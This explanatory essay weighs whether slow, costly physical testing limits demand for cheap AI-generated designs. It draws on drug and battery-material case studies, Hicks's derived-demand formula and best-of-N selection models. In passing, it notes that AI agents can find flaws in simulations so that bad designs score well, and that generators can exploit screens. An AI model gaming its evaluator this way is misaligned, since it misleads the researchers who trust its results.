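# Physical testing and construction as limits on demand for AI-generated designs

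## Designs, physical tests and the demand for both

A design specifies something to be made or done, such as a drug molecule, a battery material, a bridge or a business plan. Artificial intelligence has made designs very cheap to produce, and software can now generate millions of possible molecules in a single project. Before a design is useful, someone has to make it and find out whether it works through a physical test, which may be a reaction in a laboratory dish, a clinical trial, a prototype or a market launch. Physical tests tend to be slow and costly. Test capacity is the number of these tests that laboratories, hospitals and workshops can run in a given period, and faster software alone does not increase it.

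When the price of a good falls, people usually buy more of it, and sometimes so much more that their total spending on it rises. Designs may be an exception, since a company that can test only forty molecules a year has little reason to pay for millions of designs. But AI may also produce better designs, which could make each test more worth paying for, or make some tests shorter or unnecessary. Which effect is larger probably varies by field.

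### The four stages

Most designs that reach the market pass through four stages. Software or a person generates the design. A screen, meaning a cheap and often computational check, picks out the candidates worth testing physically. The physical test shows whether the design works, and then someone builds or sells it.

Rentosertib, an experimental drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is far along in this process. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, began with a program that ranked proteins by their likely role in the disease and put an enzyme named TNIK first. A second program generated molecules to fit a pocket in that enzyme. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company selected compounds for novelty, drug-like properties and ease of manufacture, and how chemists then made them and measured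 how well they blocked the enzyme. Some bound to it very strongly but were still poor drugs because liver extracts broke them down quickly, they barely dissolved, and they interfered with enzymes that the body uses to clear other medicines. The company redesigned the series and arrived at rentosertib about 18 months after choosing the target. The stages therefore repeat, with chemists using what they learn in the lab to guide the next round of designs.

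Tests in animals and in 78 healthy volunteers followed. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports a later trial in 71 patients over 12 weeks and plans for a Phase III (large, late-stage) trial in 320 patients over 52 weeks. It also reports that the first of those 320 patients received a dose in September 2026. That patient will not finish treatment before September 2027, and the fourth stage, sale, has not begun.

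The material is a solid electrolyte, the part of a solid-state battery through which charged atoms travel. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing*, searched for one by swapping other elements into known crystals, which gave 32.6 million candidate structures. Machine-learning models predicted that 589,609 would be stable. Further filters, beginning with the fastest calculations and moving to slower, more accurate ones, removed materials that would conduct badly, react at battery voltages, cost too much or be too stiff against the electrodes. This left 23 candidates, 18 of them with compositions nobody had reported before. The work took under 80 hours on about a thousand virtual machines.

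The laboratory results were more mixed. The team picked four materials, three of which had passed every filter. Attempts to make three of the four all produced the same well-known crystal. The fourth, a chloride of sodium, lithium and yttrium, gave an X-ray pattern that matched the predicted structure. But its conductivity at 100 °C was only about a fiftieth of what the simulations had predicted for room temperature, even though heat normally helps ions move. Microsoft (2024), whose researchers ran the search with a US government laboratory, called identifying candidates "only the first step". It said the laboratory validated the proof of concept within nine months. When the researchers published, they were still assessing how the new materials behave inside a battery.

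### Generated, tested, put to use

Any such project yields at least three counts: designs generated, designs tested and designs put to use. People often quote the number generated as if it measured the number put to use.

Designs can far outnumber physical tests. MIT News' *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* describes an antibiotic search at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that generated more than 36 million compounds and tested 24. The first of two routes produced about 7 million compounds containing a chemical fragment that had shown promise against gonorrhoea. Software cut these to about 1,000, and the team took 80 of them to outside suppliers, who could make two. One worked, first in a dish and then in mice. The second route produced 29 million compounds with no required fragment, aimed at the bacterium that causes MRSA infections.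 Filters left about 90. Chemists made and tested 22, six killed resistant bacteria in a dish, and the best cleared a skin infection in mice. None of the compounds is in use, but a nonprofit is now modifying the two best for further testing.

The number of tests does not rise in proportion to the number of compounds searched. *SyntheMol-RL* presents a model that designs antibiotics from a space of 46 billion compounds, over a thousand times the MIT total. Its developers made 79 of them, found 13 that were potent in a dish, and showed that one worked in mice. They had built the model to propose only molecules that chemists can readily make, which may explain the higher number of tests better than the size of the space does. The gap between searching and testing can be even wider in commercial work. CuspAI, a materials company, says it searched 300 trillion possible structures for one customer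 and delivered twenty candidates for further testing, according to North American Clean Energy's *CuspAI Launches ‘AI Materials Foundry’ a Global Network to Accelerate Breakthrough Discoveries*.

Cheap AI directly raises the number of designs generated, but it raises the other two counts only if other constraints ease. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect the cost of one more hypothesis to approach zero, while the cost of testing it physically stays the same unless someone invests heavily in laboratories. Blekhman makes a similar argument about time in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5 per cent of a project, making them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is illustrative, but the arithmetic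 holds for any small share.

The same two sources also give reasons to think test capacity can grow. Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, that robots already run some chemical and biological experiments, and that predictive models can reject drugs likely to fail before anyone pays for a trial. Blekhman describes a start-up, Capable, that says its laboratory can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours, using its own animal facility, pre-approved protocols and veterinarians on standby. Blekhman takes this as proof that the laboratory was the real constraint. It is also an example of a company spending money to ease that constraint because it had designs worth testing.

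A further objection is that choosing among candidates is a kind of reasoning, so AI should make that easier too. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, accepts this but replies that no amount of inference can supply a measurement that nobody has made. The reply is sound, but it leaves open how many measurements a good screen could make unnecessary. The need for measurements is rarely a problem in mathematics, because a computer can check many proofs as well as generate them. DeBardeleben cites the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 after giving about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model. Human review and correction still became the slow part of that work.

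### Price elasticity and rebound

Whether cheaper designs lead to more spending on designs depends on the price elasticity of demand: the percentage rise in quantity bought for each one per cent fall in price. Suppose a firm buys 100 designs at $1,000 each and the price then drops by 90 per cent, to $100. A drop of that size is equivalent to about 229 successive cuts of one per cent, so the responses compound. If the elasticity stays at the same value, ε, all the way down, then

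quantity after ÷ quantity before = 10^ε

spending after ÷ spending before = 10^(ε − 1)

| Price elasticity | Designs bought | Change in quantity | Total spending | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 100 | – | $100,000 | – |
| 0.5 | 316 | × 3.2 | $31,600 | × 0.32 |
| 1 | 1,000 | × 10 | $100,000 | × 1 |
| 1.5 | 3,162 | × 32 | $316,200 | × 3.2 |

The firm buys more designs at every elasticity in the table, so a large increase in candidate designs is no evidence that the elasticity exceeds one. At an elasticity of 0.5, the firm buys three times as many designs as before, but its suppliers lose two-thirds of their revenue.

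The rebound is the extra use that follows a fall in price. In the classic case, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after James Watt's steam engine had cut the amount each task required. Economists returned to the idea in the 1970s, when governments began to demand more efficient cars and people wondered how much fuel the rules would save (Michigan Public, 2025). Wikipedia's article *Jevons paradox* gives the condition for total use to rise. If efficiency doubles and fuel is the only thing travel requires, fuel use rises only if people travel more than twice as far, which means that the elasticity is above one. The article adds that most goods require more than one input, which matters a great deal for designs. People want a drug molecule only for the sake of the finished drug, which economists call derived demand. The finished drug also needs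 years of trials, and the price of those trials has not fallen by 90 per cent.

AI appears to show a strong rebound effect, with total spending rising as prices fall. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token, the small unit of text by which AI companies charge, has fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023, while spending on large language models has doubled since late 2025. These figures make it plausible that demand for tokens in general is elastic, but they can't be used to calculate an elasticity, because they cover different periods and the models improved in the meantime. Companies can also use much of what they buy with tokens, such as software or text, almost at once, whereas a molecule must first be made and tested. Spending on AI as a whole could therefore keep rising while spending on molecular designs falls.

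### Why a backlog may be invisible

Even if tests are holding back demand, untested designs mostly do not pile up, because firms and laboratories discard most candidates instead of queuing them. Storing a weak candidate has little point when software can generate another for almost nothing. Tomašev and colleagues do, however, warn of a backlog that moves to the laboratory bench.

An imagined example from DeBardeleben illustrates the difference between a stored backlog and discarded candidates. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions for a material that must survive extreme conditions. Simulations reduce these to 40, the programme chooses six to synthesise, and only two fit into the instrument schedule. The other four are a backlog in the ordinary sense, because the programme has chosen them and they are waiting for a machine. The 9,960 that the simulations removed are discarded candidates.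 The 34 that passed the simulations but were not chosen are harder to classify, since the programme may have thought them inferior or may have had no room for them.

Outsiders therefore have to infer the backlog from counts at successive stages. A steep drop from generated to tested may mean that laboratories lacked the capacity to test good candidates, or equally that the screen correctly removed worthless ones. The electrolyte search fits the first reading better. Chen and colleagues applied a strict voltage filter to concentrate their laboratory work on the most promising materials, and they acknowledge that most known electrolytes would have failed it. They think a looser filter would probably turn up more candidates among the 8,795 compounds that reached that step. In the MIT gonorrhoea search, by contrast, 78 of the 80 shortlisted compounds dropped out because suppliers could not make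 them, so more laboratory testing capacity would not have helped.

A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay proposed testing two or three lower-ranked candidates alongside the top ones, repeating this over many screens, and comparing the success rates. If the lower-ranked candidates succeed nearly as often, valuable candidates are being discarded because tests are scarce.

Company data seldom permit even the simpler inference. Insilico Medicine says that it makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per programme, has nominated 31 candidates for development, and has clearance to begin human trials with 13. The company does not explain in its announcement what happened to the other 18, which may be in preparation, for sale, shelved or abandoned. Firms also tend not to disclose their failures. Tomašev and colleagues note that AI systems working from public data may therefore propose experiments that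 a private laboratory has already tried and rejected, which would use up test capacity a second time.

The need for physical tests may keep the price elasticity of demand for designs below one, but perhaps only for a time. Over a few months, test capacity is roughly fixed, and a firm with a full laboratory can do little with extra candidates except choose among them more carefully. Over a decade, it can build laboratories, train staff and replace some tests with simulations, so demand that is inelastic today may not stay that way.

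## How scarce tests hold down demand for cheap designs

In 1932 the economist John Hicks worked out how demand for one input responds to its price when producers have to combine it with another. His reasoning was about labour and capital, but it also applies to designs and physical tests. A drug company needs both to produce a medicine, so the number of extra designs it buys when they become cheaper depends partly on what tests cost and how many it can get. *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand* (Chirinko and Mallick, 2006) sets out Hicks's result and corrects a slip in it that matters when prices fall a lot.

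### Hicks's formula

With designs as one input and tests as the other, the formula is

price elasticity of demand for designs = [s(n + e) + k·e(n − s)] ÷ [n + e − k(n − s)]

where

- k is the share of designs in the total cost of the finished product;
- n is the price elasticity of demand for the finished product;
- s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can use more designs and fewer tests: when designs become 1 per cent cheaper relative to tests, firms use s per cent more designs for each test;
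- e is the elasticity of supply of tests, the percentage rise in the number of tests on offer for each 1 per cent rise in their price.

If test capacity is fixed, e is zero. If laboratories will run any number of tests at the going price, e is extremely large. For illustration, suppose designs make up 5 per cent of total cost (k = 0.05) and n is 1.5. The three values of s in the table are also illustrative.

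| Ease of substituting designs for tests (s) | Elasticity if test capacity is fixed | Elasticity if test capacity expands freely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the middle row, a firm can make some use of extra designs by choosing more carefully which ones to test. With capacity fixed, a 1 per cent fall in the price of designs leads firms to buy about 0.2 per cent more of them for the same number of tests. Competition for tests also raises the price of testing a little, which pushes firms slightly further towards designs and brings the elasticity to 0.21.

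If capacity expands freely, a 1 per cent fall in the price of designs raises the quantity demanded by about 0.27 per cent. Substitution accounts for 0.19 of that. The other 0.075 comes from higher sales, because the fall in price takes only 0.05 per cent off the cost of the finished product and buyers purchase 0.075 per cent more of it. In both cases the quantity of designs rises by much less than their price falls, so spending on designs goes down.

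In the top row, firms use designs and tests in fixed proportions. If testing capacity is fixed, they buy no extra designs, however cheap designs become, because they could not test them. If capacity can expand freely, cheaper designs raise demand only through the small sales effect.

In the bottom row, designs replace tests very easily. Each 1 per cent fall in price brings 1.5 per cent more purchases, so spending rises. The supply of tests makes no difference here because s happens to equal n. Firms need fewer tests for each product but sell enough more products that total demand for tests stays the same.

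With these values of k and n, spending on designs rises only if s exceeds about 0.97 when test capacity is unlimited at today's price, or 0.98 when it is fixed. Test capacity therefore matters less than s. Going from no new capacity to unlimited capacity raises the elasticity only from 0.21 to 0.27, while a change in s can take it from zero to well above one. The next section uses statistics to examine how well extra candidates replace tests.

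Alfred Marshall also held that demand for an input is less elastic when it makes up a small part of total cost. Hicks later showed that this is true only if n is greater than s (Peirson 1988, *The Importance of Being Unimportant*). That condition holds in the middle row, so the small cost share of designs keeps the elasticity low. If designs made up half the cost, the elasticity with freely available tests would be 0.85, and it would pass one at a share of about 62 per cent. Designs might reach that share in products that cost little to test and build, as is true of much software, but they are unlikely to in a new medicine.

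### A 90 per cent fall in price

Hicks's formula applies to small price changes, and Hicks treated the cost share k as constant. Chirinko and Mallick point out that the share stays constant only if s equals one. When s is below one, an input's share of total cost shrinks as its price falls, which weakens the sales effect. *Marshall's Rules for Derived Demand* (Pemberton, 1989) gives numerical examples in which the standard rules produce wrong answers for this reason.

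The correction is modest here. Suppose an industry spends $5 million on designs and $95 million on tests, and designs then become 90 per cent cheaper. The results below use an s of 0.2, an n of 1.5 and the shifting cost share that Chirinko and Mallick recommend.

| | Before | After, test capacity fixed | After, test capacity expands freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs bought (index) | 100 | 160 | 170 |
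| Spending on designs | $5.0m | $0.80m | $0.85m |
| Tests run (index) | 100 | 100 | 107 |
| Spending on tests | $95.0m | $99.6m | $101.9m |
| Finished products (index) | 100 | 101 | 108 |

With a constant elasticity of 0.265, the number of designs in the last column would have been 184 instead of 170. Spending on designs falls by more than four-fifths in both cases.

The table also shows that if test capacity is fixed, the owners of laboratories and trial sites collect slightly more than the whole saving on designs, because firms bid against one another for the same tests. The owners' income rises by about 5 per cent, while the number of finished products hardly changes. If capacity can expand, most of the gain goes to customers, who get 8 per cent more products at a price about 5 per cent lower.

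These calculations assume that competition forces firms to pass lower costs on to buyers, but a company with a patented drug may not have to. If it kept its price and sales unchanged, only the substitution effect would remain, and the elasticity with freely available tests would be 0.19.

### Weitzman's argument about processing ideas

Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about whole economies long before generative AI. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman 1998) modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plants to breed new varieties. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes an inventor who takes two existing ideas, spends enough on research and, with luck, ends up with a third. Weitzman's example was Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament, which meant combining thousands of materials with the rest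 of the lamp.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand can form 499,500. Each successful pair also becomes a new idea that can combine with all the others. Turning a pair into something useful takes money, people and equipment, and the supply of these grows only as fast as the economy. Eventually there are more promising pairs than the economy can develop. More pairs then add almost nothing, and growth depends on how much the economy devotes to developing them. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth lies more in processing potential ideas into usable form than in generating them.

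If that is right, AI that proposes combinations adds to something already plentiful. But this conclusion depends on processing remaining costly, and Weitzman's model cannot show that it will. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, treats each new combination as a random draw and proves that if the number of draws grows combinatorially, the best one found can improve fast enough to sustain exponential growth. The number of combinations matters a great deal in this model. But an economy benefits from its best draw only if someone can identify it, so the disagreement depends on the cost of identifying it.

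### Evidence from American firms

If processing has become the tighter limit, firms should be finding it harder to turn ideas into growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) looked for this by matching patents to census records of American private-sector employers from 1977 to 2021. Spending on research and development roughly tripled, while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. Economists have often taken this to mean that ideas are becoming scarcer. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, for example, estimates that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

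Fort and colleagues separated two steps that earlier work had combined, the step from research spending to ideas and the step from ideas to growth. They used patents to count ideas and found that patents per research dollar rose. A 10 per cent increase in a firm's research spending was associated with roughly 2.5 per cent more patents at the start of the period and 4.6 per cent more towards the end.

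The second step, which bears more directly on Weitzman's argument, did not weaken either. In the late 1970s, firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster saw sales per worker grow 1.2 points faster. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. The part of growth that firms shared regardless of their patents declined after the early 1990s. The study cannot identify the cause, but one possibility it raises is that ideas now spread less readily between firms.

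This is good evidence against the view that American firms in general have had far more ideas than they can use. It is weaker evidence about untested designs, because companies usually patent an invention after doing some work to select it. A patent is therefore closer to a chosen candidate than to one of the millions of designs that software can generate. Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas put to use. *Patents to Products* (Argente, Baslandze and colleagues, 2025) finds that the link between patents and new products weakens as firms get larger, and suggests that market leaders file some patents mainly to obstruct competitors.

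The mix of industries also changed. Manufacturers produced 73 per cent of breakthrough patents at the start of the period and 12 per cent by the end, when firms in information, management and professional services accounted for 66 per cent. Many of those firms can probably try out an idea without a chemical plant or a clinical trial, so limits could have tightened in medicine or materials even though the average across the economy stayed stable. The data end in 2021, before the recent sharp fall in the cost of generating candidates.

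The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* uses the same findings to argue for caution about AI. If a shortage of ideas was not holding growth back, having many more may not speed it up. The group suggests the slow spread of ideas, slower growth in the labour supply and regulation as possible obstacles. These could reduce demand for designs much as a shortage of tests does, since a firm that expects trouble selling a product has less reason to develop one.

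### How far the supply of tests can stretch

Tomašev and colleagues (September 2026) argue most directly that tests will be scarce. They forecast that testing costs will stay the same and that a backlog will form in the laboratory. If so, Hicks's e, here the elasticity of supply of testing, will stay low unless someone pays to raise it.

Some of their reasons concern s instead. They argue that existing data, such as health records, can replace a new test only under strong extra assumptions, because past records show which things occurred together but not what a new treatment would cause. They value simulations as filters but regard many as crude, and they note that AI agents are good at finding flaws in a simulation that let a bad design score well. A firm relying on a flawed simulator could therefore send worse candidates to the laboratory. Both arguments imply that designs and computing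 replace only some physical tests, which keeps s down.

Their other examples concern capacity. Physicists with a new theory may have to compete for time on a particle collider that took years to build. Some materials experiments need rare elements from a few suppliers. A plant breeder who wants to know whether a crop resists drought has to try it in several climates and wait at least one growing season.

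The crop example mixes up two limits: how long a test takes and how many tests can be run. A breeder with enough fields can run a hundred year-long tests in the same year. The length of a test limits how soon the results arrive and how many rounds of redesign fit into a decade, while e measures how many tests people will supply when the price rises. The collider is a harder case, because the experiment is slow to arrange and there may be only one suitable machine.

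The supply of tests is also more flexible for one firm than for a whole industry. A biotechnology company that pays enough can get more tests almost at once by hiring a contract research organisation, a business that runs experiments and trials for others. If all its competitors do the same, they bid for the same technicians, animals and patients. The ease with which one company can order extra tests is therefore poor evidence that the whole industry could.

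### The case that testing will expand

The investment condition in Tomašev and colleagues' forecast leaves room for a serious objection. AI that improves candidates could draw money into testing, because investors build laboratories when tests are profitable, and better candidates make tests more profitable. Suppose a trial costs $100 million and a successful drug would be worth $900 million. With a 10 per cent chance of success, the trial is worth $90 million on average, which is less than it costs. At 15 per cent it is worth $135 million, and a company that lacks a trial site has good reason to pay for one. AI could also do much of the work involved in testing, from writing protocols to scheduling instruments. Both effects would raise e over time.

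Hicks's formula accounts for the fall in the price of designs but not for this improvement in their quality. In the earlier example, where designs only became 90 per cent cheaper, the owners of a fixed number of test facilities earned about 5 per cent more. If each test also yields as many successes as two did before, they earn about 32 per cent more, which is a much stronger reason to build more facilities. If capacity can then expand freely, firms run about 50 per cent more tests than they did originally.

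Spending on designs still falls in that case, from $5 million to about $2.1 million. It would return to $5 million only if each test yielded about four times as many successes, or if tests became about 75 per cent cheaper. If tests became 90 per cent cheaper along with designs, the finished product would also cost 90 per cent less, and spending on designs would roughly triple. The objection therefore requires a large fall in what firms spend on testing for each success, through either better candidates or cheaper tests. Extra laboratories at today's prices would not be enough, but automated laboratories are one possible source of that fall.

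In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives reasons to expect such a fall. He starts from the same economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and he suggests similarly asking how much additional intelligence would help with a given task. The returns to intelligence diminish where the outside world is slow. Cells grow at their own speed, many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and particle physicists have too little data to choose between the theories they already have.

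Amodei nevertheless thinks that these limits would be severe at first but that AI would increasingly get round them, except for physical laws. A sufficiently capable AI would do everything a biologist does, including inventing methods and directing experiments, and might learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. Amodei estimates that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, with drug trials taking perhaps a year. Amodei is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times, though many projects could still run side by side.

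Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries, many of them tools for measuring or altering living things, drive most of biology's progress, and that a larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. His best evidence is the history of gene editing. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in other organisms. If the essential facts were available for much of that time, the delay was because nobody had thought of the idea.

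This argument challenges Weitzman's picture, since a better measuring tool is a design that makes other designs cheaper to test. It is less persuasive about ordinary candidate molecules. CRISPR was one exceptional insight, and its history does not show that a firm with a thousand plausible molecules and forty test slots would benefit from a thousand more molecules. The tenfold figure is also a guess by Amodei, who heads a company that sells AI, and it concerns systems far more capable than a program that generates molecules.

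One commenter on a forum copy of *Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei concedes too much, and doubts anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable, especially if AI becomes much more capable than the essay assumes. That is a fair point about the distant future, but a company selling candidates today has to stay in business until then. Even on Amodei's account, tests are scarcest at the beginning, when designs are already cheap but the new laboratories and methods do not yet exist.

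## What one more candidate is worth when few can be tested

In Hicks's formula, spending on cheap designs depended mainly on how easily a firm can substitute extra designs for tests, and the values used for that were only illustrative. A simple statistical model gives a better idea of what one more candidate is worth. Suppose a firm can run only one test, so it scores every candidate with a screen and tests the one with the highest score. An extra candidate raises the average quality of the one it picks, and that increase is what the extra candidate is worth.

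### The best of N candidates

Suppose that the true values of the candidates and the errors of the screen both follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve. The expected gain from picking the top scorer of N candidates, compared with picking one at random, is then

gain = ρ × σ × E(N)

where

- ρ is the predictive validity of the screen, the correlation between its scores and real performance;
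- σ is the spread of true values among the candidates, measured as a standard deviation;
- E(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The formula follows from treating each score as the true value plus an unrelated error. The errors widen the spread of the scores, giving them a standard deviation of σ/ρ. The top score lies E(N) standard deviations above the average score, a lead of E(N)σ/ρ. Part of that lead is luck, because picking the highest score also favors large errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against an imperfect measure of quality, calculates the expected true lead by multiplying the lead in score by the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences. That share is ρ², so the expected true lead is ρσE(N).

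The table gives the gain in units of σ.

| Candidates screened | E(N) | Gain at validity 0.2 | Gain at validity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.97 | 2.43 |

A firm with ten candidates and a screen of validity 0.2 can reach a gain of 0.77 either by screening 10,000 candidates or by keeping the ten and raising the screen's validity to 0.5. Each tenfold increase in candidates adds less than the one before, because E(N) grows roughly as √(2 ln N).

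A firm with forty test slots does slightly better than a firm with one slot and the same number of candidates per slot, because it can take the best forty from one large pool. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of ten random draws averages 1.54.

Drug researchers screen molecules with docking software, which estimates how well each one fits into a protein. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a search of 2.6 billion molecules with a search of 7 million for the same protein. If docking scores were normally distributed, the best score in the larger library would lie about 6.2 standard deviations from the average, against 5.2 in the smaller one, an improvement of about a fifth from 370 times as many molecules. The larger search produced better scores, and in the laboratory it yielded more potent molecules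 and a higher hit rate (the share of tested molecules that bind) among the top scorers. Only the larger search found molecules that measurably switched the protein on or off. The comparison is weak, however, because the researchers tested just 34 molecules from the smaller library.

An earlier search supports the assumption that docking scores are informative. *G protein-coupled receptors*, a review of drug discovery for a large family of proteins, reports that Lyu and colleagues docked 138 million molecules against a dopamine receptor. About 24 per cent of the compounds they tested were hits, and the hit rate fell almost steadily as the scores got worse.

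### How many candidates a firm will buy

A firm should go on adding candidates until the next one costs more than it adds to the expected value of the pick. With E(N) close to √(2 ln N), the gain from one more candidate is about ρσ ÷ [N√(2 ln N)], with σ now measured in money. The firm therefore buys the number N at which

price of a candidate = ρσ ÷ [N√(2 ln N)]

If N rises by 1 per cent, the right-hand side falls by 1 + 1/(2 ln N) per cent. Turning this round gives the price elasticity of demand for candidates:

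elasticity = 1 ÷ [1 + 1/(2 ln N)]

The price elasticity of demand for candidates is 0.82 at ten candidates, 0.93 at a thousand and 0.97 at a million. It approaches one but never reaches it, so a lower price always reduces total spending, though not by much.

Suppose that one standard deviation of true value is worth $10 million and the screen has a validity of 0.2. Exact values of E(N) then imply that a firm paying $580 per candidate will screen about 1,000 and spend $580,000. If the price falls by 90 per cent, to $58, the firm will screen about 8,600 and spend $500,000, which is 14 per cent less. The same fall in price cut spending by more than 80 per cent in the earlier calculation with Hicks's formula, which assumed that designs were poor substitutes for tests. That calculation greatly understated how many candidates a firm can use when it is able to rank them.

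The price of one more candidate includes screening it as well as generating it. If each step costs $1 and AI makes generation 90 per cent cheaper, the total falls only from $2 to $1.10. In docking, screening is already the larger cost. According to *Regression-Based Active Learning for Accessible Acceleration of Ultra-Large Library Docking*, docking one compound takes a few seconds of processor time, and researchers usually go on to test a few hundred compounds. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* puts the number of molecules listed for sale at close to 100 billion. At three seconds each, docking them all would take one processor about 9,500 years. Researchers have therefore written programs that find most of the best-scoring molecules while docking only a fraction of the library.

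The result changes if true values have a fat tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a high value x shrinks in proportion to 1/x^a. A smaller exponent a means a fatter tail. If the screen ranks such candidates well, the expected value of the best one grows in proportion to N^(1/a). The gain from one more candidate is then proportional to N^(1/a − 1), and setting it equal to the price gives

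elasticity = a ÷ (a − 1)

The elasticity is greater than one for any a above one. With a = 3 it is 1.5, so a 90 per cent fall in price triples spending. With a = 2 it is 2, and the same fall in price raises spending tenfold.

The firm in this example still runs only one test, so fixed test capacity cannot by itself rule out a rebound large enough to raise total spending. Such a rebound depends on whether the best candidates are worth many times more than merely good ones and whether a screen can find them.

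The kind of tail probably differs between fields. A material's conductivity or strength has physical limits, while a few business ideas earn thousands of times more than a typical one. Economists have modeled innovation with both kinds. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* that Kortum derived steady growth from Pareto tails in 1997, whereas Jones's model works even with thin tails.

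### When the top scores are mistakes

Fat tails in the screen's errors have the opposite effect. Suppose a screen has a validity of 0.5, except that it gives an absurdly high score to one candidate in a thousand, regardless of quality. With 100 candidates, the test slot has a 10 per cent chance of going to one of these flukes, and the expected gain is still about 1.1σ. With 1,000 candidates, the chance rises to 63 per cent and the gain drops to 0.6σ. With 10,000, a fluke is practically certain to get the slot and the gain is close to zero. Beyond about 130 candidates, adding more makes the firm worse off, even if they are free.

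*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version of this for errors that are independent of true values and have a sufficiently fatter tail. As the score required for selection rises, the expected true value of the selected candidates falls back to the average of the whole pool, which is no better than choosing at random. This happens because an extremely high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from a huge true value.

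Choosing candidates by score can be worse than choosing at random if the score's errors depend on true values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) constructs a case in which pushing the score higher makes the expected outcome worse without limit, even though the errors average zero. With normal errors, it finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that if values and errors are independent and both have fat tails, the result depends on which tail is fatter. The elasticity of a/(a − 1) therefore holds only where extreme successes are more common than extreme mistakes.

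Even with thin tails, a screen becomes less informative among the highest-scoring candidates. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* describes a case in which stricter selection keeps improving the true value of the selected candidates, while the correlation between score and value among them falls to zero. A screen can therefore produce a good shortlist without reliably ranking the candidates on it.

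AI-generated designs may make large errors more common because a generator, unlike a fixed chemical library, can exploit flaws in the screen. A firm can protect itself by ignoring implausibly high scores or by adding a second screen that makes different mistakes. In the dopamine receptor search, people also inspected the top candidates by eye. The candidates they chose bound more strongly, but the hit rate did not improve.

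### Better screens or more candidates

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, used a similar model to ask why new drugs had become more expensive to develop while the tools for finding them had become much faster. They gave each candidate two scores, one from a screen and one from a final evaluation, such as a regulator's decision. Both scores were normally distributed, and the correlation between them was the predictive validity. A candidate went forward if its screening score passed one threshold, and was a true success if its final score passed another. They then calculated the share of candidates going forward that would succeed.

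In this model, speed is useful because it lets a firm be more selective. A firm that accepts only the top thousandth of its candidates has to screen about a thousand for each one it accepts. Scannell and Bosley varied the number screened per acceptance up to ten million, with either one candidate in 100 or one in 100,000 capable of success. Across much of that range, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved the success rate more than screening ten times as many candidates. In some cases, a change of 0.1 offset a hundredfold change in the number screened. When the correlation was very low, screening several orders of magnitude more candidates made almost no difference.

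The best-of-N formula gives results of a similar size, although it measures average value instead of the success rate. For a firm with 1,000 candidates, raising validity from 0.2 to 0.3 is worth as much as increasing the number of candidates 1,000-fold, to a million. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 is worth about a 23-fold increase, and from 0.8 to 0.9 about a fourfold increase. Adding candidates is therefore a weaker option than improving the screen when the screen is poor, which is often when researchers are most tempted to rely on volume.

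Several mediocre screens in a row do not easily replace one good one. Scannell and Bosley considered a case in which a tenth of all candidates could succeed and each screen passes the top tenth of the original candidates.

| Screens used | Correlation between all measures | Candidates screened per true success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70 |
| 4 | 0.3 | about 739 |

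The single good screen let through a smaller share of failures than the two or three weaker ones. With the four poorest screens, about half of the candidates that passed every stage were failures. Adding a screen can lower the success rate if it mostly repeats the previous one and has little connection with the final result. Two laboratory methods may agree with each other and both poorly predict what happens in patients.

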